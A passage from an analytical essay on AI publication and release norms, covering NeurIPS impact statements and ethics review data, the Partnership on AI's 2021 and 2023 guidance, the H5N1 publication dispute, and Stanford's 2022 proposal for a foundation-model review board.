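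The conference's documents are consistent if the promise to authors covered only the written statement, so that a good paper could be rejected for harmful methods or data but not for a poor statement. The four rejections support this reading, because the papers had strong technical reviews and the program chairs gave ethics as the reason. Liu and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken about 2020. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were still asking two years later whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

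### The checklist that replaced the statement

New program chairs replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics, limitations and social impact, and authors could point to the relevant parts of their paper in their answers. One question was whether they had discussed any potential negative effects of their work on society. Authors had to complete the checklist but could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, and reviewers were to reward candour about harms.

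The new format made the discussion of harms easier to skip. Authors could now put it anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine. A paragraph on misuse therefore took up space that authors could have used for another experiment, whereas in 2020 it had not counted towards the limit.

Ethics review, by contrast, grew. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, however weak its technical reviews, so that all the authors could learn from the comments. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. An ordinary reviewer flagged a paper by ticking a box and choosing the area of concern. Two ethics reviewers were then supposed to assess the paper, and the authors could reply to them. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair took the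 ethics comments into account, and the most serious cases went to the program chairs and the ethics review chairs.

Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The program chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight eventually passed. They rejected one other paper on ethical grounds, because they and the ethics review chairs judged that its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rejected one more paper, partly for ethical reasons.

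The ethics reviewers could not reject papers, which was probably wise given how often they disagreed. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. If one reviewer's concern had been enough to block a paper, about 65% of these papers would have failed. Leaving the decision to the program chairs avoided the bias against publication that arises when any one person can veto a paper.

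### What reviewers flagged, and how little of it concerned release

The table shows how many main-track papers reviewers flagged for each concern. A paper could count in several rows, and some papers flagged in 2022 had no stated concern.

| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
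| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| All flagged papers in the main track | 265 | 362 | 395 |

These figures don't show how many papers raised the danger that publication itself would help someone cause harm, because no category covers only that danger. The closest categories are harmful applications (the conference's example was human-rights concerns) and privacy and security (its example was consent). The 2021 retrospective by Bengio and colleagues lists some release problems among the common issues. Some authors had described attacks on publicly deployed systems without first adequately warning the people responsible for them, and others had built text, image or voice generators that could produce disinformation. But most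 of the list concerns other matters, such as withdrawn datasets, copyright, the treatment of paid annotators and missing approval for research on people.

These problems are important, but the unilateralist's curse has little to do with many of them. A researcher who used private photographs without consent has already done wrong, whether or not a rival could have published the same result. The system NeurIPS built mainly checks research conduct, and hazardous publication is a small part of its work.

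Sources differ on how many papers were flagged in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in all. A year later, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) gave 362 and 112, or 474 in all, in a table marked as preliminary. Neither account explains the difference. The later chairs may have recounted after withdrawals and assigned some papers to a different track, but that is a guess. They cannot simply have removed mistaken flags, because the count for the datasets track went up. On either count, reviewers flagged about 4.5% of the 10,858 submissions.

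Many of the flags in 2022 were false alarms. Reviewers had given no specific concern for 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers, and the organisers checked these by hand and found no apparent problem in 103. In the datasets track, 31 of the 81 flagged papers had confirmed issues. The ethics chairs considered the issues in four of these papers severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the track chairs.

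In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 papers, or 3.77%, down from the revised 4.37% for 2022. This drop is thin evidence for the organisers' conclusion that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. Main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern in 2023, whereas in 2022 they had left that field blank for 80 flagged papers. Excluding those 80, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The organisers also reported that flags for bias had nearly tripled as a share of flagged papers, but they had divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total. The correct increase was from 13% to 31%.

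Chance also strongly influenced which papers the specialists saw. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees to test how consistent its reviewing was. One committee flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Across the whole conference, only eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer.

One reviewer's concern was enough to start an ethics review. A mistaken flag only took up some specialists' time, so missed papers were the bigger problem. Late in the process, the 2021 chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Even if ethics review could prevent a paper's release, it would be a weak safeguard because it found dangerous papers so unreliably.

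### What authors wrote when they had to reflect

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer to see whether its authors had in effect declined to write one, and treated all longer statements as genuine attempts. They counted 10% of papers as opting out, with a rate of 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied papers. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative".

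OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest impact statement, at 4,337 words. In EleutherAI's view, most of the harm from GPT-3 came from publishing that paper. Authors can evidently write about social effects at length and still publish the information others need to copy their work.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 statements from 2020 by theme. They examined which effects authors mentioned, such as those on privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as how specific and certain the authors were and what remedies they recommended. Jessica Hullman, who worked on this research, later described many of the statements as fairly vacuous, saying they mentioned privacy or fairness but engaged little with existing work on either.

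Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 anonymous respondents through social media, mailing lists and chat groups. Of these, 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it, and authors who expect this have little reason to write carefully. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", though others valued being made to reflect. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages may not hold for NeurIPS authors in general.

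Once the separate statement became optional, most authors left it out. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them (32.9%). They checked twelve of the remaining papers by hand and found no missed discussions. They then classified a random sample of 231 statements. Authors discussed benefits in 36% of these, although the conference had asked about harms. They proposed a way to reduce harm in only 11%, and had put one into practice in 2.2% (five papers). Many assigned the problem to others, such as people applying the method, later researchers or the whole subfield.

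Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. The sample covered accepted papers that had gone through ethics review and a few rejected ones whose authors agreed to publish the reviews, so most of the rejected papers are missing. Ethics reviewers mostly wanted risks explained more fully and seldom asked authors to withhold anything. They recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing it in 6%. One reviewer asked the authors to remove an example of an attack. Another wrote that a paper demonstrating an attack on privacy should ideally have a defence ready at the same time, but accepted that a fuller discussion of possible protections would help.

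Some ethics reviewers excused a paper because its risks were common to its whole subfield. One concluded that the possible misuse of an image generator was not unique to the method and should not prevent acceptance. This reasoning is fair to individual authors, who would otherwise be penalized for a problem that many others share. But if every review panel reasons this way, none will ever object to the subfield's total risk, however large it grows. The same difficulty arises when AI developers compare each new open model only with those already available.

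None of these studies measured whether the requirements changed what researchers chose to study or release. Doing so would require comparing authors who had to reflect with similar authors who did not. A reader of Hullman's blog proposed excusing half the papers at random and looking for differences a year later. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, so it would know how to organise such a trial. The results might still be hard to interpret, because authors excused from the statement could have picked up the habit of reflection from colleagues or earlier conferences.

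The clearest sign of the NeurIPS process's wider influence is a report by Luccioni and colleagues that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the process as a reason. These reviews affect whether a project is approved, so they can take effect much earlier than a conference's review can.

### The rules in 2026, and at other conferences

NeurIPS still used the checklist in 2026. According to the checklist guidelines, the organisers reject papers without one before review. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they need no separate section on broader impacts, though they should still consider possible harms. It also sets out a code of ethics, first published in 2023. Under the code, researchers whose models carry a high risk of misuse should release them with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Researchers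 who find a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

The same code of ethics encourages openness. Under it, authors should give outsiders access to what they need to scrutinize the work, including code and model weights, and enough information to reproduce the results. The 2021 checklist likewise treated "yes" as the better answer to whether authors had supplied their code and data. This openness helps other scientists find mistakes, but it conflicts with the advice to restrict a dangerous model, and authors have to resolve the conflict themselves. For example, OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2's training code would have followed the advice on misuse but gone against the advice on reproducibility.

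Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS remain advisers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main review as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting papers. The program chairs can still reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, regardless of the paper's scientific quality. In past cases, they gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

By early 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had returned to the older approach of requiring a separate impact statement, as Jessica Hullman describes in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. For authors with little to add, the organisers supplied a ready-made statement that the work has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. They warned authors to think before using it, because the statement would be visible if someone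 later flagged the paper. Hullman suggested that authors instead cite existing critical research when they discuss related work, which they already know how to do. A reader replied that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, which the reader thought would be worse than harmless boilerplate.

The North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) had a similar experience with ethics review at its 2021 conference, where it accepted six papers after setting conditions and rejected one. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the chairs called the review highly valuable but very difficult to do well. They concluded that a program committee was not the best group for the task and that as much of the review as possible should happen before authors submit a paper.

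### Why rejection does not stop release

NeurIPS allowed authors to publish a paper online as a preprint, before the conference had made any decision about it, in 2020 and still did in 2026. Its formatting files include a preprint option. Reviewers must not look for preprints, so that they can judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, but everyone else may read them. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS defends the practice as a way for authors to establish the date of their work and share it promptly.

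Suppose a team discovers a method for getting past the safeguards of a widely used AI system. It posts the paper and code in May and submits the paper to NeurIPS the same week. A reviewer flags the paper in July, the ethics reviewers object, and the program chairs reject it in September. By then anyone interested has had four months to copy the code. The team has lost a publication, but the conference has neither prevented nor delayed the release.

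Rejection can also make a paper more widely available. Under the 2026 rules, a rejected paper's authors have two weeks to choose whether to make it public, with their names, on the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing. The conference can revoke the publication status of a paper that breaks its code of ethics, but this too affects only the paper's standing.

The threat of rejection could still influence authors before they submit. A student who needs an accepted paper might leave out a dangerous detail to avoid trouble with the ethics reviewers. But authors would have to know what counts as too dangerous and expect reviewers to notice it. The 2021 figures suggest that neither is likely, since two committees rarely flagged the same paper and the program chairs rejected only one of more than nine thousand submissions on ethical grounds. The incentive is weakest for company laboratories that have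 commercial reasons to release a model and can announce it on their own websites.

An earlier review would have more effect. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares the NeurIPS statement with institutional review boards, the university committees that approve research on human subjects. Researchers need a board's approval before they begin, but submit to a conference after finishing the work. However, these boards mostly consider direct harm to the people being studied, and seldom what others might do with the results. Prunkl and colleagues also note that the boards' decisions vary widely even on this narrow question, so an early review of broader dangers would probably be inconsistent too.

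Their comparison includes SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, which faced such a dispute openly. In 2015 researchers submitted a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites were accessible. After long debate, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The committee could have rejected the paper, but the field had not yet agreed on what the rule should be.

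### The organisers' answer

NeurIPS ethics reviews were meant to prompt reflection, and their organisers have never presented them as a way to block dangerous research. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2021 retrospective that the reviews were to be "educational, not prohibitive". Luccioni and colleagues added in 2022 that strict requirements would burden some authors more than others, because laws and ethical standards differ between countries and many researchers have no review board to consult.

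The ethics review process had some success as education. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews in 2021, and some improved their papers considerably. Liu and colleagues found that the authors who replied were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. Education could also reduce the unilateralist's curse without a binding rule, if thousands of researchers learned to demand stronger evidence before releasing something risky. Bostrom and colleagues propose raising the threshold for acting in this way as one remedy. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that impact statements could help researchers coordinate by revealing where they agree and disagree about a risk.

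However, an author who writes a short statement alone in under two hours does not learn how many others could release the same thing or what they think of it, so the author cannot tell how high the threshold for release should be. Other researchers can read the statement only once it is public, usually together with the finding it describes, so they cannot advise the author on that decision, though they may learn something for their own next one.

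Of the four questions, NeurIPS did best on consultation, since people outside the research team examined the flagged papers and told the authors their concerns. But these reviewers advised on whether to accept a paper, and seldom on whether the authors should release the work. Authors came closest to deference when they complied with conditions, as with the eight papers in 2021, but they did so to get published, and mostly had to add or change material, not withhold it. The rules covered everyone who submitted a paper, far more people than staged release ever bound, but a researcher could avoid them by publishing elsewhere. Timing was the greatest weakness, because the review began after the research was complete and often after the preprint and code were public.

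## The Partnership on AI's publication guidance, 2021 and 2023

NeurIPS could set rules only for papers submitted to it. The Partnership on AI also wanted to reach the rest of the field, including company laboratories that announce models on their own websites. It names Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft as its original funders, so its guidance would cover releases by several of its own backers.

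The Partnership can bring competitors together and publish advice, but it cannot make them follow it. Chesbrough (2020) argued in *Competitor collaboration before a crisis* that its success would depend partly on "credibly enforcing safe practices within the industry". Access Now, a human-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition, while the Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. One former member's complaint is limited evidence, but Access Now had joined to influence companies.

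### From a dinner to a white paper

The Partnership's work on publication norms began with a dinner it held with OpenAI in early March 2019, weeks after OpenAI withheld most of GPT-2. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests were asked to act as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Groups considered invented breakthroughs, such as systems for generating video or finding security flaws in software, and discussed whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model. One conclusion was that a single organisation's review probably could not suppress a result for good, because other laboratories might be making similar progress. It seemed more realistic to ask what defences people could build during a delay of months or years.

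In a short survey after the dinner, 20 researchers fell into three camps. Some thought openness was best in almost every case, some favoured a review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, everyone should use the same norms instead of each organisation designing its own. Any remedy for the unilateralist's curse needs people to want a common rule even when they disagree about what it should be. The dinner did not settle how to choose that rule or whether the camps that lost would comply.

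More meetings followed over the next two years, including a workshop with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and a full day at NeurIPS 2020. One panel that day, listed in Campbell's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2021), included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce. OpenAI and Salesforce had released GPT-2 and CTRL, respectively, on different terms the year before. Rosie Campbell then led the writing of the Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on 6 May 2021. More than 30 people contributed (Partnership on AI, 2021), but according to the acknowledgments, the text should not be taken as the view of any member organisation, so companies whose staff had helped to write it were not committed to following it.

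### Six recommendations without penalties

The white paper concerns "downstream consequences", meaning the effects on society when people apply a piece of research. Its recommendations are for individual researchers, research team leaders, and conferences and journals. The Partnership on AI attached no penalties to these recommendations, so the last column of the table lists what could happen in practice.

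| Recommendation | Who decides | What follows if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Report a paper's contribution, likely consequences and computing power | Each researcher | Nothing, unless a conference asks for the information |
| Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research | Each researcher | Nothing |
| Review consequences early in a project | Heads of teams and laboratories | Nothing from outside the organisation |
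| Commend researchers who point out possible harms | Heads of teams and laboratories | Nothing from outside the organisation |
| Assess how well authors have considered consequences | Conferences and journals | Nothing for the venue; where a venue does assess this, careless authors may get worse reviews |
| Review risky papers in a separate process | Conferences and journals | Nothing for the venue; where a venue does review them, it may refuse a paper or set conditions |

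The request to report computing power is relevant to the unilateralist's curse. Among other benefits, the figure shows what resources someone else would need to train a similar model. This helps groups estimate how many others could make the same release, and so how high each should set its threshold. However, the figure is published with the paper, so it can inform only later decisions, and would-be attackers can also use it to learn what resources they would need.

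Researchers making small advances could cite someone else's discussion of the risks and add only what was new about their own work. The Partnership's rule of thumb was that a larger contribution called for more original reflection. It acknowledged in a footnote that a small improvement to a technology with known harms can push it past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate review.

Early review within an organisation has the best timing of the six ideas, because a team can still change a project before there is anything to release. The suggestions range from a formal approval process to seminars where colleagues ask difficult questions. The Partnership expected that conferences would rarely need to withhold a paper if teams dealt with risks in advance. But the reviewers would work for the organisation that wanted to release the project, so nobody outside it would have a say.

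The advice to commend people who identify harms responds to a real problem with caution, which is that researchers told to wait for a review may lose credit to a rival who publishes first. On its project page, the Partnership on AI suggested that authors could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that later proves they had already written it, and ask the journal to hold the text until an agreed date. This would reduce what academics lose by waiting, but it would do little for a company worried about losing customers to a faster competitor.

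The same page lists several forms of delayed release. In one, a group waits for an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. This is sensible for any one group, since its restraint achieves little once a rival publishes. But if every group adopted the rule, the one most eager to publish would set the date for all of them.

### The proposal for a separate review

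The sixth recommendation comes closest to a joint decision. Ordinary reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and whether its authors have thought about the consequences. The Partnership on AI proposed that a different, more varied group of experts judge the consequences of any paper that seemed to pose a significant risk but was otherwise good enough to accept. The experts would first look for a way to publish the paper in some form, perhaps by removing the passages most useful to an attacker, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. If nothing worked, the journal or conference might withhold the paper.

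The white paper gives no voting rule for such a panel and leaves each venue to work out the roles of editors, program chairs, referees and ethics experts. Giving each expert a veto would bring back the bias against publication, while a panel that only gave advice might not sway an editor who was keen to publish. The Partnership also admitted that the field had no agreement on which research was risky. It suggested risk levels like those that biologists use for laboratories, with extra scrutiny for work that, for example, makes some activity vastly easier to do on a large scale or lets a machine impersonate people.

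As at NeurIPS, authors could get around the panel's decision by posting their work online. The white paper notes that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review entirely, so it asks researchers to report consequences voluntarily.

A suggestion on the Partnership on AI's project page might have avoided part of this problem. Laboratories could consult a pool of security specialists, social scientists, ethicists and even science-fiction writers before any release. These experts would sign strict confidentiality agreements so that companies could show them unpublished work, and laboratories that followed their advice might earn a certificate. A laboratory could still ignore the experts, but they would see the work in time to advise on its release, and a certificate that customers or funders valued would give the laboratory some reason to follow their advice.

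### Biology's experience with editors and an advisory board

The white paper also encourages the field to explore an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on biological research that others could misuse. A year later, Stanford researchers proposed a review board for AI models. By then, biology had nearly two decades of experience with both journal screening and an outside board.

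Journal editors acted first. In February 2003, a little over a year after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals published a joint statement on scientific publication and security. They agreed that if an editor judged that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. But each editor would still apply this principle alone. An author whom one journal refused could try another, so the journal least worried about misuse would in effect decide for the rest. The Partnership on AI recalls that in 2018 a journal published a paper on synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists feared that it could help someone bring back smallpox.

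The NSABB faced its hardest case in 2011. H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

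Neither the authors nor the journals had to follow the NSABB's advice. Fouchier's medical centre said its researchers had reservations but would observe it, which is group deference in the strict sense. *Science* was willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but no such system existed. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization judged that nobody could set one up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The next month the NSABB considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by June.

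In its white paper, the Partnership on AI concluded from this episode that the power of such a board is unclear, because after the reversal nobody could know whether the journals would have followed the original advice. That is a fair reading, but the board did get two competing journals to delay papers they wanted to publish by several months while outsiders debated them. No review body in machine learning had managed that by 2021. The reversal is also poor evidence of failure, since a board that can change its mind after seeing new arguments is less likely to block useful work permanently.

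The case was less encouraging about timing and enforcement. The board saw the papers after the teams had finished the experiments, and Fouchier had already described the result at a conference in September 2011. The American government had helped fund both projects, which gave it influence over the researchers that it lacks over a company training models with its own money. The white paper adds that the NSABB is an American body and AI would need equivalents in other countries.

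Redaction failed mainly because there was no safe way to share the withheld details with those who needed them. AI developers can partly solve this problem for models by offering access through their own servers. But like the flu researchers, they have no safe way to share a written method, such as a new way to defeat a model's safeguards, with only those who need it.

### The risks the Partnership saw in its own advice

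The Partnership described its recommendations as "a first step", asked for criticism, and spent six pages on how they might go wrong. The white paper was never meant to be a binding procedure, so it is unfair to fault it for lacking the force of one. Its account of the risks also explains why a stronger version would have been hard to design.

Researchers might treat poorly designed rules as a formality, and those who resented them might then distrust better ones. Many NeurIPS authors had written brief, grudging statements the year before, which suggests that this worry was sound. A review could also give a false sense of security. Nobody can foresee every consequence, and people who believe they have dealt with all the risks may stop looking for any they missed.

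The Partnership on AI warned venues against judging a paper's risk only by what its authors had written about it, because authors might hide the gravest dangers if describing them could lead to rejection. Reviewers would therefore have to find dangers themselves. The Partnership also feared that authors would play down their contribution to avoid discussing its consequences. That seems less likely, because authors need to persuade reviewers that their contribution is large. A frank discussion of misuse could also serve as a guide for someone planning harm, so the Partnership suggested that reviewers might read the full discussion and the public a shortened one.

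A company may withhold its data or code because it fears misuse, or because it wants to stop competitors from copying a product. The white paper acknowledges that observers find it hard to tell these motives apart, and the project page's list of things that could go wrong includes a company that protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility." This is the most awkward problem for a shared norm, because other developers have less reason to hold back in return if they suspect that the first one is simply guarding a product. Connor Leahy suspected this of OpenAI before they spoke. Reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements could check a company's reasons, but only if the company gave them access.

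### The 2023 guidance on deploying models

The white paper had noted that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and launching a product, and that the industry had no common rules for launches. On 24 October 2023 the Partnership released a draft set, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can use it for many tasks. The Partnership on AI (2023) said it had worked on the text with people affiliated with Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and presented it as guidelines for "voluntary action".

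On the Partnership on AI's website, developers choose one of three levels of model ability and one of four types of release, and the site shows the relevant guidelines from a list of 22. Each guideline has baseline practices and more demanding optional ones. In the website's version, ten guidelines apply to a specialised model with open weights, such as one that generates music. All 22 apply to a frontier model that people can use only through the developer's servers. The full list includes testing by outsiders before launch, a channel for reporting incidents, and rules for withdrawing a model.

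The Partnership provides no checklist for frontier models with open weights. Instead, it recommends that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in how they manage the risks, and suggests that open release may become viable later. This is the only passage in either document that advises against a whole class of release. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) summarised it as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models, which is somewhat stronger than the original. Developers decide for themselves when they are confident enough, and the Partnership asks them to set their own rules for when not to release a model.

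The guidance defines a frontier model mainly by comparison, as one that significantly advances on the current state of the art, and in 2023 it listed GPT-4 and Meta's Llama as examples of the level below. A developer that caught up with the best closed model could therefore classify its own model at the lower level and follow the advice for releasing it openly. Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model with open weights in July 2024 and called it the first open model at frontier level, but because it roughly matched existing closed models, it arguably fell outside the Partnership's warning. However, the first open model with a given ability may matter more to people who want to misuse that ability than the first closed model with it.

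Another criterion could give the opposite answer, because a model also counts as frontier if its developer lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, as many ordinary AI agents do in 2026. The Partnership tells developers to choose the higher level in doubtful cases, but nobody else checks the choice. Two developers with equally capable models could both follow the guidance in good faith and still decide differently about whether to release them openly, which recreates the unilateralist situation.

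The Partnership did not become stricter afterwards. *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to the American government, argued that specific restrictions on open models are justified only when needed to address a differential or marginal risk. That November, the Partnership published checklists for three common situations, including the open release of models below the frontier and the release of frontier models with restricted access.

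### Who took up the advice

The white paper's clearest support came from *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which called the advice timely in an editorial published within two weeks, *How to be responsible in AI publication* (2021). *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journal also announced it would ask for an ethical statement from authors whose research involved identifying people. The endorsement was less independent than it looks, because the white paper thanks Liesbeth Venema of the same journal for a significant contribution. The new requirement also covered only a narrow range of papers and did not provide for a separate panel.

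The Partnership on AI counts Meta's use of its publication norms in 2022 as a success among companies. Meta had trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. It published the smaller versions and offered the largest to researchers only on request. But it also released its notes and logbook from the model's development, and it cited the Partnership's first recommendation, which asked researchers to disclose more about their work, as a reason for doing so.

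Conferences were slow to adopt ethics review. NeurIPS had announced its checklist before the white paper appeared, so the checklist was not a result of it. At the end of 2022 Srikumar and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the white paper, wrote that ethics review practices had "yet to be widely adopted", and that leading computer vision conferences had none. They suggested that venues might find it easier to start with a voluntary process. Earlier that year the Partnership had held a workshop for conference organisers with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. The resulting report, CIFAR's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), offers a "menu of options" such as training for reviewers, awards for ethically careful papers and rolling deadlines. None of its five main ideas involves delaying or withholding a dangerous paper.

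There is even less evidence that developers followed the 2023 guidance. The Partnership had planned to gather case examples every year through a public reporting process. Since the launch, the project's page, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, has listed analyses and a workshop but no developer's report, and its newest entry dates from November 2024. The Partnership can get companies to report on a narrower subject, since 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, described how they had applied its separate framework on AI-generated media. Developers may have used the deployment guidance internally without announcing it, and many of its practices, such as outside testing, became common for other reasons too.

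Of the four questions, the Partnership's two documents do best on consultation, since people from rival companies, universities and civil society spent years discussing release together, though mostly in general terms and seldom about a particular model. There is no clear case of deference. Meta cited the norms when making a release it favoured, and the achievements the Partnership lists for 2022 and 2023 include no model or paper that somebody withheld against their own judgement. The advice was meant for nearly everyone who might publish or deploy a model, a wider group than NeurIPS could reach, but it was not binding. Its timing was sound where it asked teams to consider harm at the start of a project or to restrict a frontier model at first. However, the separate review, the only proposal that could have let outsiders refuse a paper, would usually have begun after researchers were free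 to post the paper online.

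## The proposed review board for foundation models, 2022

A year after the Partnership on AI's white paper, a group at Stanford University proposed a standing board that would consider requests for access to AI models one at a time. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) described the idea in a blog post, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published on 17 May. Percy Liang directed the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which are general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Foundation models have so many possible uses that no developer can foresee every danger or benefit, so the group wanted researchers from many fields and backgrounds to examine the models.

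Liang and colleagues called it "problematic for each foundation model developer to determine its release policy independently". They described the unilateralist's curse without naming it, arguing that a single developer could do great harm by releasing something powerful and unsafe. They also thought that if developers did not share what they learned, each would have to rediscover the same harms, and the public would suffer for it. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, Liang compared release to climate policy, where one party's decision affects everybody else. Liang and colleagues wanted a fair way of deciding to be in place before stronger models arrived. Their post did not argue that the models of 2022 were too dangerous to publish.

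### Developers' choices in the spring of 2022

Developers differed widely in how much access they gave to their models. Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest language models but had not released the models. Microsoft let selected academics use a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI offered API access to the general public. EleutherAI and BigScience, a project led by Hugging Face, favoured open release.

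Meta had just released its OPT models, but the largest, OPT-175B, was available only on request. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access under a non-commercial licence. The team found that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and considered the technology premature for commercial deployment. But they also argued that the research community could define risk and harm collectively only if it had models to study.

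Zhang and colleagues at Meta thank Liang and Bommasani, who were later among those who proposed the board, for discussing the responsible release of OPT with them. Meta still set the terms of access itself. The board would have given outsiders a regular part in such decisions.

### How the board would have worked

Rather than submit models to the board for approval, a developer would publish a call for proposals, listing the models it could share and the research it considered most important. Researchers would reply with two or three pages on what they hoped to learn, what access and computing power they needed, and how they would limit any harm.

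The board's chairs would assign each proposal to at least three members, one of them from the developer. These reviewers would judge its scientific merit, importance and ethics, and could question the researchers or negotiate a different form of access. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request. The developer would make the final decision, but the board would tell the wider community if the developer went against the recommendation.

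The board's members would come from universities, industry and civil society, and would understand the technology and its social effects. Liang and colleagues warned that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, and that a board without any might achieve little. They did not say how many members the board would have, who would appoint them or who would pay for it. They expected general norms to emerge from individual decisions, much as courts build up case law.

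Suppose a university team asks for a copy of the weights of a company's language model to test whether the model can be made to repeat private addresses from its training data. One reviewer thinks the study is valuable. Another fears that publishing the method would help people extract the addresses, so the team agrees to report any problem to the company first. The company's reviewer does not want the weights to leave its servers, so the team agrees to work with them there. The chairs recommend approval. The company could still refuse, perhaps because the results might embarrass it, and the only consequence would be that people knew it had ignored the board's advice.

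The team could then try another developer with a similar model, as an author rejected by one journal can submit to another. The Stanford group anticipated part of this problem and asked researchers to link related proposals so that reviewers could coordinate. This would have helped only if the other developers also used the board.

### What the board would have lacked

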